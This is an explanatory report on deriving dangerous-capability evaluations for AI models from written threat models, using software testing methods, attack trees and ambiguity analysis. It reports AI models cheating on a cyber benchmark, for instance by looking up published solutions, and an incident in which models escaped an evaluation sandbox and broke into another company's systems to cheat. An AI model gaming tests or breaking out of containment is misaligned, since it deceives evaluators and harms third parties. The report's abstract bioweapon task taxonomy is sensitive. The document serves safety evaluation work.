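# Generating dangerous-capability evaluations automatically from written threat models

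## What is being automated, and what software testing already knows about it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or making a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Each test is, or should be, based on a threat model, which is a written account of an actor, a goal, the steps to it, the resources assumed and the harm that would follow. Specialists have mostly turned threat models into tests by hand, but language models have been writing test questions for other language models since about 2022, and the people who run evaluations would like to automate more of the work.

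A threat model can be short, as in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sets one out before comparing twelve commercial models on chemical and biological danger. The adversary has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, can question a commercial model over many turns, and has no laboratory. The path to harm has three steps: finding out what the model knows, getting past its refusals, and obtaining instructions concrete enough to act on. The paper also lists what the threat model excludes, including long stretches of autonomous action by the AI model.

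One example of an evaluation is Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built by December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, and this one imitates a fictional company doing sensitive research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the model starts on an attacker's machine with network access but no login. It must work out for itself how to take control of the research part of the network by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that the system stores.

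A high score on a test like that doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill "dangerous" only if it removes or weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. The same answer from a model might matter a great deal to a novice and not at all to a state weapons programme. Evaluators are therefore often interested in uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with the model than with the tools already available. On Zero Energy, AISI measured what the models could do alone and, as Zorz notes, did not measure uplift. It is hard to know what a score is evidence of without a threat model that specifies the actor and the obstacle.

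According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI has committed to keeping a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, but an internal group approves these threat models and no third party validates them.

### Why have a machine write the tests?

Good tests take a long time to build, and lately they have not lasted. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on the cyber range Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

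The five months were useful. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the range clearly separated the models, and AISI took the results as support for OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the two newer ones. But once a model succeeds every time, the success rate can't rise any further, so testers can only measure how much faster and more cheaply the next model does the same thing.

The complaint was already common in July 2026. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models had saturated in months. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so his claim should be discounted somewhat,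 but AISI's figures from May support the same conclusion.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even under a deliberately tight limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a length.

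A test that has become too easy also hides important differences between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with the main developers, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on single-task challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, where one model succeeded in every finished run and the other in none. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found the same problem behind a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was really ahead of GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks in use were so close to the maximum that a large gap in exploit-writing skill barely showed.

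Expertise and materials can also be expensive or hard to obtain. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built on serious unpublished flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Canal puts the market price of a single such flaw at $50,000 to $100,000. One AI developer dismissed the problem, saying its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet, which is an alarming form of automation. In biology and chemistry, the scarce resource is knowledge. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warns that holders may guard the relevant information closely and that developers may have no access to people who know it.

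Machine-written tests would not fix everything testers complain about. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, through a connection shared with other testers that cuts them off at a usage cap. Having more tests would not give them more access, and could make the shortage worse, since somebody still has to run them all.

### Model-based testing

Software engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s. In model-based testing, they derive tests from an explicit model of how a system or its surroundings behave, using a stated rule to select the tests. In this report, a "test model" is a simplified description of behaviour, and the "target model" is the AI model being tested. In *A taxonomy of model-based testing approaches*, Utting, Pretschner and Legeard (2011) explain that the method is motivated by problems with ordinary test writing, which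 tends to be unstructured, poorly documented and impossible to reproduce, and depends on the individual engineer's ingenuity. Many AI evaluations could be criticised on the same grounds.

Their account divides the work into stages. For example, suppose the requirements for a bank card are that it blocks after three wrong PINs in a row and that the count goes back to zero whenever the holder enters the right one.

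An engineer turns the requirements into a test model. Here it has four states: no wrong tries, one, two, and blocked. The test model has to be simpler than the card, or checking it would take as much work as checking the card. It should also be somewhat independent of the programmers' own design, so that their mistakes don't carry over into the tests. Writing the test model often exposes gaps in the requirements. For example, the two rules leave open whether the count of wrong tries resets when the holder takes the card out and puts it back.

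Even this card allows endless sequences of PINs, so the engineer needs selection criteria. One example is "reach every state", which is a coverage criterion, a rule for which parts of the specification the tests must exercise before the set counts as complete. The criterion is then turned into a list of test case specifications precise enough for a program to use, such as reaching "one wrong try" or reaching "blocked". A generator searches for sequences that satisfy them. Three wrong PINs in a row pass through all four states, so one test case satisfies every specification on the list. Sometimes no sequence satisfies a specification, which means the test model rules that situation out.

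To make an abstract step such as "wrong PIN" executable, a component called an adaptor turns it into actual digits, sends them to the card, and translates the reply back into the terms of the test model. Utting and colleagues warn that the adaptor is usually a significant proportion of the workload.

The last step is the verdict on whether an outcome counts as a success, and whatever decides this is called the oracle. In the card example, the test model is the oracle because it predicts that the third wrong PIN will block the card. *A Taxonomy of Model-Based Testing* (Utting, Pretschner and Legeard, 2006), an earlier version of the taxonomy, allows verdicts of pass, fail and inconclusive, the last for cases that cannot be decided yet.

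A trace link is a recorded connection between a test and the part of the specification it is meant to test. If the bank moves to five tries, the engineer can follow the link from the blocking rule to the test that needs rewriting. Mutation testing judges a set of tests by planting known faults and counting how many the tests detect. It can show that a set of tests is poor even when the set is complete by its own criterion. The test above would detect a card that blocks only after four wrong PINs. Although the test reaches every state, it would miss a card that never resets its count, because the test never enters a correct PIN. Exposing that fault takes a sequence such as wrong, right, wrong, wrong, since the faulty card blocks at the end and a sound one doesn't.

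On paper, at least, the stages carry over to AI evaluations fairly well.

| Stage | Bank card | An evaluation such as Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The bank's two rules | The written threat model |
| Test model | Four states and the moves between them | The attacker's steps, in a fixed form |
| Selection criterion | Reach every state | For example, test every step at least once |
| Test case specification | Reach "blocked" | Get from outside the network to control of the research domain |
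| Executable test | Three actual PINs and a card | A simulated network, a starting machine, a goal and a budget |
| Verdict | Pass if the card blocks | Success if the model recovers the right password hash |

### Where a capability differs from a bug

Utting and colleagues describe the goal of testing as finding differences between a system's behavior and the behavior intended in its requirements. For dangerous capabilities, there is no intended behavior to compare against. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra as a general-purpose model, with no specification of whether it should be able to take over a hardened network, and people found out afterward what it could do.

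Developers do write thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI described its "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. To place a model below this level, testers have to show that it lacks both abilities, which no number of failed attempts can quite do, even though the threshold looks a bit like a requirement. OpenAI found that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for the forthcoming Astra.

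Utting and colleagues class attacker models as descriptions of a system's environment, which specify its inputs but not its expected outputs. Tests derived from such a description therefore have no real oracle and can check little more than whether the system crashes. A threat model is an attacker model. It describes what the attacker wants and does, but not how to tell whether a particular piece of attack code works or a particular laboratory protocol is sound. AISI avoided this problem by choosing a goal that a program can check. A laboratory protocol has no equivalent of a password hash to check against, so Jin and colleagues had a language model grade the answers. It scored them about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did.

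Flawed capability evaluations also tend to mislead in a different direction from flawed software tests. A software test with a mistake, such as a wrong expected result, tends to fail on good code, and an engineer investigates. If a capability item (one question or task, with its setting and scoring rule) lacks a file that the target model needs, the model fails. Hardly anyone investigates, because the failure looks like good news. The result is false reassurance, meaning a low score that comes from flawed tests and hides a capability the model has.

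This contrast has limits, because software can also fail silently, as the card that never resets shows, and capability tests can overstate danger. Zorz reports that on Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal and skip a stage of the attack that AISI had meant them to complete. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cyber benchmark. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

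Those are large errors, and they made the models look more capable on that benchmark than they were. But the auditors had successes to examine, and a suspicious pass leaves a record of how the model did it, whereas a failure caused by a broken item looks much like one caused by inability. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more rigorous testing doesn't confirm. A result like that gives people a reason to run the better test, which a low score is much less likely to do.

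A model's results can also vary by chance from one attempt to the next. AISI reported that in its tests in the spring of 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. A model with a three in ten chance of success on each attempt will fail three independent attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A tester who stopped after those three failures could easily report that the model can't solve the range. In software engineering, model-based testing handles systems that behave differently from run to run by using test cases that branch according to what the system does.

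Software testing has much less to offer on how effort affects results. The bank card blocks or doesn't block, however hard the tester tries, but a language model's result depends on how much effort goes into drawing the capability out. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, around 8% of the shorter cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million. When AISI raised the budget per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could do reliably rose from roughly two hours to 14. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. More compute doesn't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. More compute seems to help most on tasks where a model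 can check its own work, which include hacking.

The threat model's description of the actor is the only principled basis for deciding how much effort a test should make. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests matching the effort to the actor, with simple prompt tricks for a basic attacker, and further training of the model plus custom software around it for an expert. It also warns that a study shorter than the real attacker's campaign may underestimate what that attacker could do. Cost is a useful check. By Constantin's account, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost $168. It is hard to think of an attacker worth modelling who couldn't pay that, so a test that spends much less needs a good reason.

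The last difference is probably the hardest to engineer away. Somebody can write down both of the card's rules in full, but a threat model describes people and the world, so it omits a lot. Engineers cannot use a test model to test anything it leaves out, as Utting and colleagues pointed out in 2006. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives several reasons for the omissions. People can apply a general-purpose AI model in fields its developer never considered. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, some of them physical, and the AI model may help with only a few. Testers often cannot reproduce an attacker's time, money or niche knowledge, and in some cases trying would be dangerous or unethical.

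An incident in July 2026 illustrates such an omission. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. A threat model built around a human outsider, such as the one by Jin and colleagues, does not include attacks by the model being tested, and theirs explicitly excludes long autonomous action. Tests that covered every line of it would still not have covered this kind of attack.

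Tests derived step by step from a list contain only the steps on that list. A test that fixes only the goal can partly avoid this limitation because it leaves room for routes nobody thought of. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute planted no route into the network and that the models found attack paths it had not put there on purpose. However, testers learn less from a failure about which step stopped the model, and somebody has to build a whole network.

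Generating evaluations automatically involves several steps, in roughly this order. People write the threat model in a form that tests can be derived from, and resolve its ambiguities before any tests are written. They decide what the tests must cover. A rule-based tool or a writer model (the language model that writes the tests) then generates the items, each of which needs an answer key or a grader to decide what counts as success. Testers check the items before using them, taking particular care if one model writes, takes and grades the same test. They run the items on the target model, dealing with refusals, handling sensitive material and keeping the testing contained. Then they trace each result to the relevant threat and use the results to correct errors in the threat model.

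## Writing a threat model that tests can be derived from

Suppose a small group with ordinary programming skill wants to steal a company's records. The group has to get into the company's network (step A). Once inside, it needs wider access, and there are two ways to gain it (B and C). Then it has to take the data out unnoticed (D). An attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps, would express this as:

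Goal = A AND (B OR C) AND D

AND means the attackers need everything it joins, and OR means that any one option will do.

This invented case is deliberately simple. Nobody could derive a fair test from it yet, because it doesn't specify how much time the group has, how well the company defends itself, or whether the group could carry out the theft without AI.

### What the threat model has to state

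A threat model needs at least seven fields before a person or program can derive tests from it. They are filled in below for the example.

| Field | In the example |
|---|---|
| Actor and skill | A few people who can program but have never broken into a network |
| Resources | Three months, $10,000 and ordinary laptops |
| Goal | Copy the customer records of a mid-sized company |
| Steps and their relation | A AND (B OR C) AND D, in that order |
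| Necessary steps | A and D always, plus either B or C |
| Baseline without AI | How often such a group succeeds with search engines and free hacking tools |
| Harm threshold | The rise in successful thefts that would call for stronger safeguards |

Developers often leave the actor and resources vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Three of the twelve describe no attacker, and others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, a company that builds coding models, is unusually specific and describes its cyber attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. The paper proposes six attributes for describing any attacker: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation,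 infrastructure, money and time.

If the threat model omits these, whoever writes the test will choose them by accident. One such choice is the number of attempts the target model gets. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about an 87% chance in 100. Either setting could be right, depending on how many attempts the attacker could make.

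The goal in a threat model should name a target as well as an aim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines each of its nine scenarios by an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). In two of the scenarios, the same kind of criminal group uses the same kind of ransomware attack, once on a small business and once on a large one. The comparison is meant to show whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. If the threat model named no target, a test writer could build either company's network, and the AI model being tested might fail on one and succeed on the other.

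The relation between the steps can change the result a lot. Suppose the target model succeeds in tests at A 80% of the time, at B and C 30% each, and at D 50%, and that the steps are (unrealistically) independent. If the group can try both B and C, it gains wider access 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), and the whole attack works about 20% of the time. If somebody lists the four steps without the OR, a reader will probably assume that the attackers need all of them, and the estimate falls to 3.6%. Murray and colleagues also use a third operator, CHOICE, for cases where any one method is enough but the attacker can try only one. With CHOICE between B and C, the attack works 12% of the time.

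Threat models also often include steps that would help an attacker but aren't essential. Murray and colleagues include a step only if failing at it would clearly make the whole attack fail. Otherwise, a target model can fail a test of an optional step, and testers will be reassured even though an attacker could skip that step.

People can disagree about which steps are real barriers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives an example of a well-described threat model in which a few novices with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 try to make a dangerous pathogen. It assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for them, so the evaluation tests whether the AI model can troubleshoot laboratory work. But Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models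 Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that is hard to write down. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may be falsely reassuring. If they are right, a low troubleshooting score is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

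The baseline is what the attacker could do without AI, and nobody can convert a score into uplift without it. Murray and colleagues estimate it before they consider AI at all, mostly from data gathered before attackers used AI much. Experts then review the estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with their supporting reasons, and he objected to all three.

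Other researchers measure the baseline directly. For *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark of three biology tasks, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, who spent 175 hours on the tasks without AI. Their average scores were 33%, 22% and 20%, and all the AI models beat the median expert on all three tasks. This is a useful baseline for experts working alone, but a threat model about novices requires measuring what novices can do with and without the AI model.

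The last field is how much harm would be too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the cyber threshold of the technology company G42, which refers to operations that "could cause critical damage". That phrase is too vague to derive a test from. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is more useful because it converts capabilities into expected deaths. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, it estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The figures are very uncertain, but a test writer can use them to decide what size of effect to look for.

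The threshold for harm also has to be translated into a threshold for test scores. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to report which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they decided this before running the test. In their example, a score below the novices' score of 60% is strong evidence against the capability, while anything higher is only weak evidence for it and calls for more testing. Without an agreed threshold, testers could disagree about whether a score of 55% is reassuring or alarming.

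Language models can draft all of these fields, but the numbers need care. Murray and colleagues compared experts simulated by language models with nine human experts on a single scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities of success. On quantities such as the number of attackers, though, the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift, and they were more certain of their answers. There is too little data on AI-assisted attacks to know which group was more accurate. Still, automating lower, more confident estimates is worrying because the main danger is false reassurance.

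### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

The fullest published example of deriving tests from a threat model is *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), which covers bacterial weapons. It starts from three complaints about existing question sets, such as the 1,273 multiple-choice biosecurity questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark.

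Their main complaint is that the questions don't correspond to the steps of an attack. A model could get only 25% of a set right, but if those answers added up to fairly complete instructions for one important task, its overall score would understate the danger. Many questions may also depend on the same skill, so that one improvement in the model changes ten or twenty answers at once.

Ackerman and colleagues also object that existing benchmarks treat all attackers alike. A state weapons programme would ask about cutting-edge techniques, while a small extremist cell would ask much more basic questions. They think low-skilled groups matter more than the benchmarks imply, because these groups are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. Their third objection is that much of a biological attack involves non-biological tasks, such as choosing a target and avoiding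 the police, which benchmarks mostly ignore.

Their alternative is a hierarchy with five levels. Categories are broad areas of activity, such as acquisition or production. Each category is divided into elements, and each element into tasks, which are specific activities an attacker would need to carry out or would benefit from. Each task has queries, which are questions an attacker might ask to complete it. Each query has prompts, which are the exact words a tester gives the AI model.

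The team drafted the top two levels, and ten biosecurity experts with backgrounds in government, intelligence and medicine corrected them. The corrected version had nine categories and 27 elements. The team called it a "schema" instead of the usual "chain" because real plots loop back and branch. The same ten experts then listed tasks that were specific to biological weapons and likely to stay relevant for at least five years. After the team merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

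Each task has a necessity label, either essential or "preferred but not necessary", and context labels that record whether it applies in every case or only to certain agents, objectives or pathways. The experts also classed each task as technical, operational or a mixture, and guessed how much a language model could help with it.

Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 queries. The non-experts, who were graduate students or people with similar training, stood in for attackers without a scientific background. At least three people worked on every task, and five on those where AI seemed likely to help most. The team cut the list to 1,361 by removing queries people could easily answer without AI, merging duplicates, and setting aside queries about terrorism in general.

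| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
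| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
| All | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 11.6 |

Attack enhancement and operational security have far fewer queries per task than the rest, probably partly because the team set aside queries relevant to any kind of terrorism. That keeps the set focused, but it is in some tension with the third complaint, since avoiding the police is much the same problem whatever the weapon. Ackerman and colleagues suggest putting those queries into a more general security benchmark, and a tester would need both benchmarks to cover the whole attack.

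Two further papers turn this work into a finished test. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) cut more than 7,000 candidate items to 1,010. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran those items on one AI model and had people evaluate the responses.

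Of the seven fields, the framework handles steps and necessity best. It also has a rough baseline, because the team dropped anything that was easy to answer without AI. It is weaker on the actor. It accounts for low-skilled attackers through its choice of query writers, but the published task labels don't record skill, so a program couldn't use them to select the tasks that matter for a novice. The labels also don't fully record how tasks combine. They show whether a task is essential or belongs to a particular pathway, but not whether two optional tasks are alternatives.

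*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) criticises the framework for being "task-centric" and for having no escalation rubric, a scale for how far a model's response has moved from refusal towards a workable plan. It promotes a rival taxonomy that has such a rubric. The lack of a rubric is a fair criticism, because without one it is harder to say when a response crosses a harm threshold. But being organised around tasks seems more like a strength in a framework for generating tests.

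### Prose, attack trees and formal models

The same threat model can take several forms, and the forms from which a machine can derive more also cost more to write.

| Form | What a machine can derive | Cost of writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Almost nothing by fixed rules; draft tests if a language model reads it | Low |
| Attack tree | Every listed route, a test for each step, and how the results combine | Experts have to agree on each split |
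| Formal model | Also the starting and finishing conditions of each test, and routes missing from the tree | Somebody has to model the whole system |

Language models have made prose much more useful for generating tests than it was with earlier software testing tools, which needed stricter specifications. But a writer model given a paragraph about "a small group" will produce a test even if the paragraph doesn't mention time or money. It will fill in the missing fields itself, perhaps differently each time, and the finished test may not show that it did.

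A simple program can find the two routes through the example attack tree (A, B, D and A, C, D) and request tests of both. The weakness of attack trees is their labels. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) point out in *Is my attack tree correct?* that the labels usually describe in a few words what the attacker wants to reach, but not where the attacker starts. For step D, "take the data out unnoticed", one test writer might start the target model with full access to the records, while another might start it outside the network. The second test would measure the whole attack, so a failure would reveal little about D.

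Audinot and colleagues fix this by defining each step as two conditions, one that holds before it and one that holds after. In their example, a burglar wants to reach a safe without being detected by a camera. The building has two rooms, two locked doors, two keys, a camera and a window that may be open. They describe every possible situation with a few variables, such as the burglar's position and whether the camera is on. The goal is to get from "outside, no keys, doors locked, camera on" to "in the second room, undetected".

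A program can then compare the tree with the building. If an expert had drawn only the route through the doors, the program could find the route through the window and report that the tree omits it. The two conditions are just as useful to a test writer, because the starting condition specifies how to set up the test environment and the finishing condition supplies the oracle.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of work. Audinot and colleagues found that real systems are too complex for attack trees to be generated fully automatically, so a person still had to make some of the splits. In 2017 their tool could handle the rooms and doors of a building but not yet its computers. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), which proposes a different formal check, calls labelling every node for it "tedious". People can describe a simulated company network completely because they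 built it, but it is hard to imagine an equally complete description of a laboratory, let alone of the people working in it.

Murray and colleagues found even ordinary attack trees impractical. No single network could represent a class of targets, data on specific networks was sparse, and a full tree would have needed too many expert estimates. They instead used a flatter model based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. For each scenario, they pick the tactics the attack requires and assume the attacker must succeed at all of them. They split a tactic into specific techniques, joined by AND, OR or CHOICE, only where the extra detail seems worthwhile.

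Those objections matter less for testing than for estimating risk. Somebody who builds a cyber range has to choose a specific network anyway, and can measure success rates on it instead of asking experts to guess them. For most threat models, the best compromise is probably a shallow attack tree with starting and finishing conditions for each step. This gives a test generator most of what it needs without a model of the whole system.

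### The routes that defenders miss

A threat model written in a stricter form can still miss attacks that nobody thought of, and Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has this problem. As far as they know, nobody on the project had ever planned a biological attack, and real attackers may have stronger motives for finding unusual routes.

Expert review is the usual remedy, but psychologists have found that people are bad at noticing what a diagram omits. *Fault trees*, a 1978 paper on diagrams that break a system's failure into possible causes, reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from them. The expert who caught all three of Murray and colleagues' false numbers had an easier task, because he could see the errors. Adding a branch for "any other way" helps less than it should. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, note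 that when branches are removed from a fault tree, people don't move all of those branches' probability to the "all other" branch.

The 1978 paper also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. Something similar could easily happen when people or programs write a fixed number of items per task. In the biothreat framework, acquisition has 24 tasks and weaponization has ten, but the difference might partly reflect how finely the experts divided each one.

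More detail doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. An expert estimating whether a state attacker would get into a network can draw on how often such attacks succeed by any method, as Murray and colleagues point out. If the expert has to list the methods, the list "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities". Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when there is good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

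Test writers can do the same by leaving some steps whole. In the example, they could put the target model inside the network and ask it to gain wider access by any means, instead of testing B and C separately. If it finds a third way, they can add that to the tree. AISI's Zero Energy applied this idea to an entire attack. Ackerman and colleagues planned to have participants of varying skill play the attackers in realistic scenarios, partly to find prompts that their hierarchy had missed. A formal model can reveal only routes that are possible within it, so a program will find the open window but not a roof hatch that nobody recorded. Asking a language model for missing routes takes little effort and is worth doing, but it has learned from much of the same literature as the experts, so if it found none, that would be only weak evidence that the tree is complete.

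The objection is a good reason to distrust low scores, but not to abandon attack trees. If a tree omits an alternative, the estimated chance of success will be too low. Suppose the group in the example has a third way to gain wider access, E, at which the target model succeeds 60% of the time. The whole attack then has about a 32% chance of working, not 20%. A high score on every necessary step of a known route is worrying however many other routes exist. A low score is most reassuring on a step that every known route shares, such as A. Even then, the group might avoid having to break in by bribing an employee to copy the records.

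## Finding and settling ambiguity before any test is written

Two people can fill in every field of a threat model, agree on the wording, and still build different tests because the wording is ambiguous. Often neither of them notices. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about what a requirement means without knowing it.

Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, retell an example from requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a software system should do. The rule was to shut off some pumps if the water level stayed above 100 metres for more than four seconds. "Level" could mean the average, median, root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or minimum over the four seconds. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. But the tank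 had large, fast waves, so the water could be dangerously high and still dip below 100 metres often enough to keep the pumps running. Berry and colleagues admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because nobody had told them about the waves.

### Kinds of ambiguity

The table gives an invented sentence for each of the main kinds, using the data theft from the previous section.

| Kind | Sentence in a threat model | Readings that lead to different tests |
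|---|---|---|
| A word with two senses | "The group breaks into one of the company's clients." | A customer's network, or a computer that connects to the company's server |
| Unclear reference | "The group finds the records among the backups and copies them." | Copies the records, or copies all the backups, which are much harder to take out unnoticed |
| Unclear scope | "The AI model can't help with all of the steps." | It helps with none of them, or with only some |
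| Vagueness | "The group takes the data out quickly." | Within minutes, or within days |
| Omission | "The group takes the data out unnoticed." | Unnoticed by a part-time administrator, or by a security team on watch day and night |

An attack tree removes one common form of unclear scope, because the brackets in A AND (B OR C) AND D show which steps belong together, but the wording of each step's label can still be ambiguous.

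Double meanings and unclear references are easy to fix once spotted, but vagueness is harder. Berry and colleagues point out that no investigation can settle whether a man 1.8 metres tall counts as "tall". Likewise, somebody has to choose a number for "quickly" and defend it. Omissions can be larger than they look. One of their examples is a request for a way to protect a small group of people from a hostile environment, which an igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all satisfy. Vagueness and omission probably cause most of the trouble in threat models, since many developers describe attackers only as "low-skilled".

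### Three readings of "meaningful help"

Suppose the threat model describes the AI model's dangerous capability as giving "a novice meaningful help in gaining wider access". The group is already inside the company's network and can gain that access by method B or method C. The quoted phrase has at least three readings, and each leads to a different test.

The model might count as helping if it names the right method. To test this, a tester describes a simulated network, asks how someone with an ordinary login could get wider access, and marks the answer against a key. Helping might instead require steps that work, in which case a program carries out the model's instructions exactly as written and checks whether they succeed. Or the model might count as helping only if a novice who uses it finishes the job. The tester then has to recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half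 only search engines and free hacking tools, and count how many in each half succeed.

Here are invented results for two target models.

| Reading | Test | Pass mark | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right method | One question on each of 20 networks | 16 right | 19 (pass) | 12 (fail) |
| Produces working steps | A program follows the steps on the same 20 networks | 10 successes | 13 (pass) | 6 (fail) |
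| Gets a novice to finish | 50 novices with the model, 50 without, one day each | 10 more successes with the model | 2 more (fail) | 14 more (pass) |

Model X writes good instructions for an expert, but novices give up when their screen doesn't match the description. Model Y's first answer is often wrong, but over a long conversation it asks what happened and corrects itself, which the first two tests give it no chance to do. A developer who ran only those two tests would restrict X and release Y, although only Y helps novices.

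A model that fails the cheapest test could still pass the others, so no reading is an obviously cautious default. The third reading fits this threat model best because it measures what the group achieves, but it is by far the most expensive to test, and no writer model can generate the 100 novices it requires. Even under that reading, "meaningful" is vague. The pass mark of ten extra successes is a choice, and the threat model's harm threshold has to justify it.

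### How to settle an ambiguity

Requirements engineers have several remedies for ambiguity, and the order matters. Comparing independent readings is a sensible first step, since people who discuss a sentence first tend to settle on one reading without noticing the others. Berry and colleagues describe a test, which they credit to Davis, in which ten people interpret a sentence. If their interpretations differ, the sentence is probably ambiguous. If they agree, it may still be ambiguous, because an eleventh person might read it differently. For a threat model, the readers should write down what would count as a pass. If they only paraphrase, one may turn "meaningful help" into "real assistance" and everyone will seem to agree. The readers should also have different backgrounds. Engineers in many other fields would have taken "water level" to mean the root mean square, which was the correct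 reading for the pumps.

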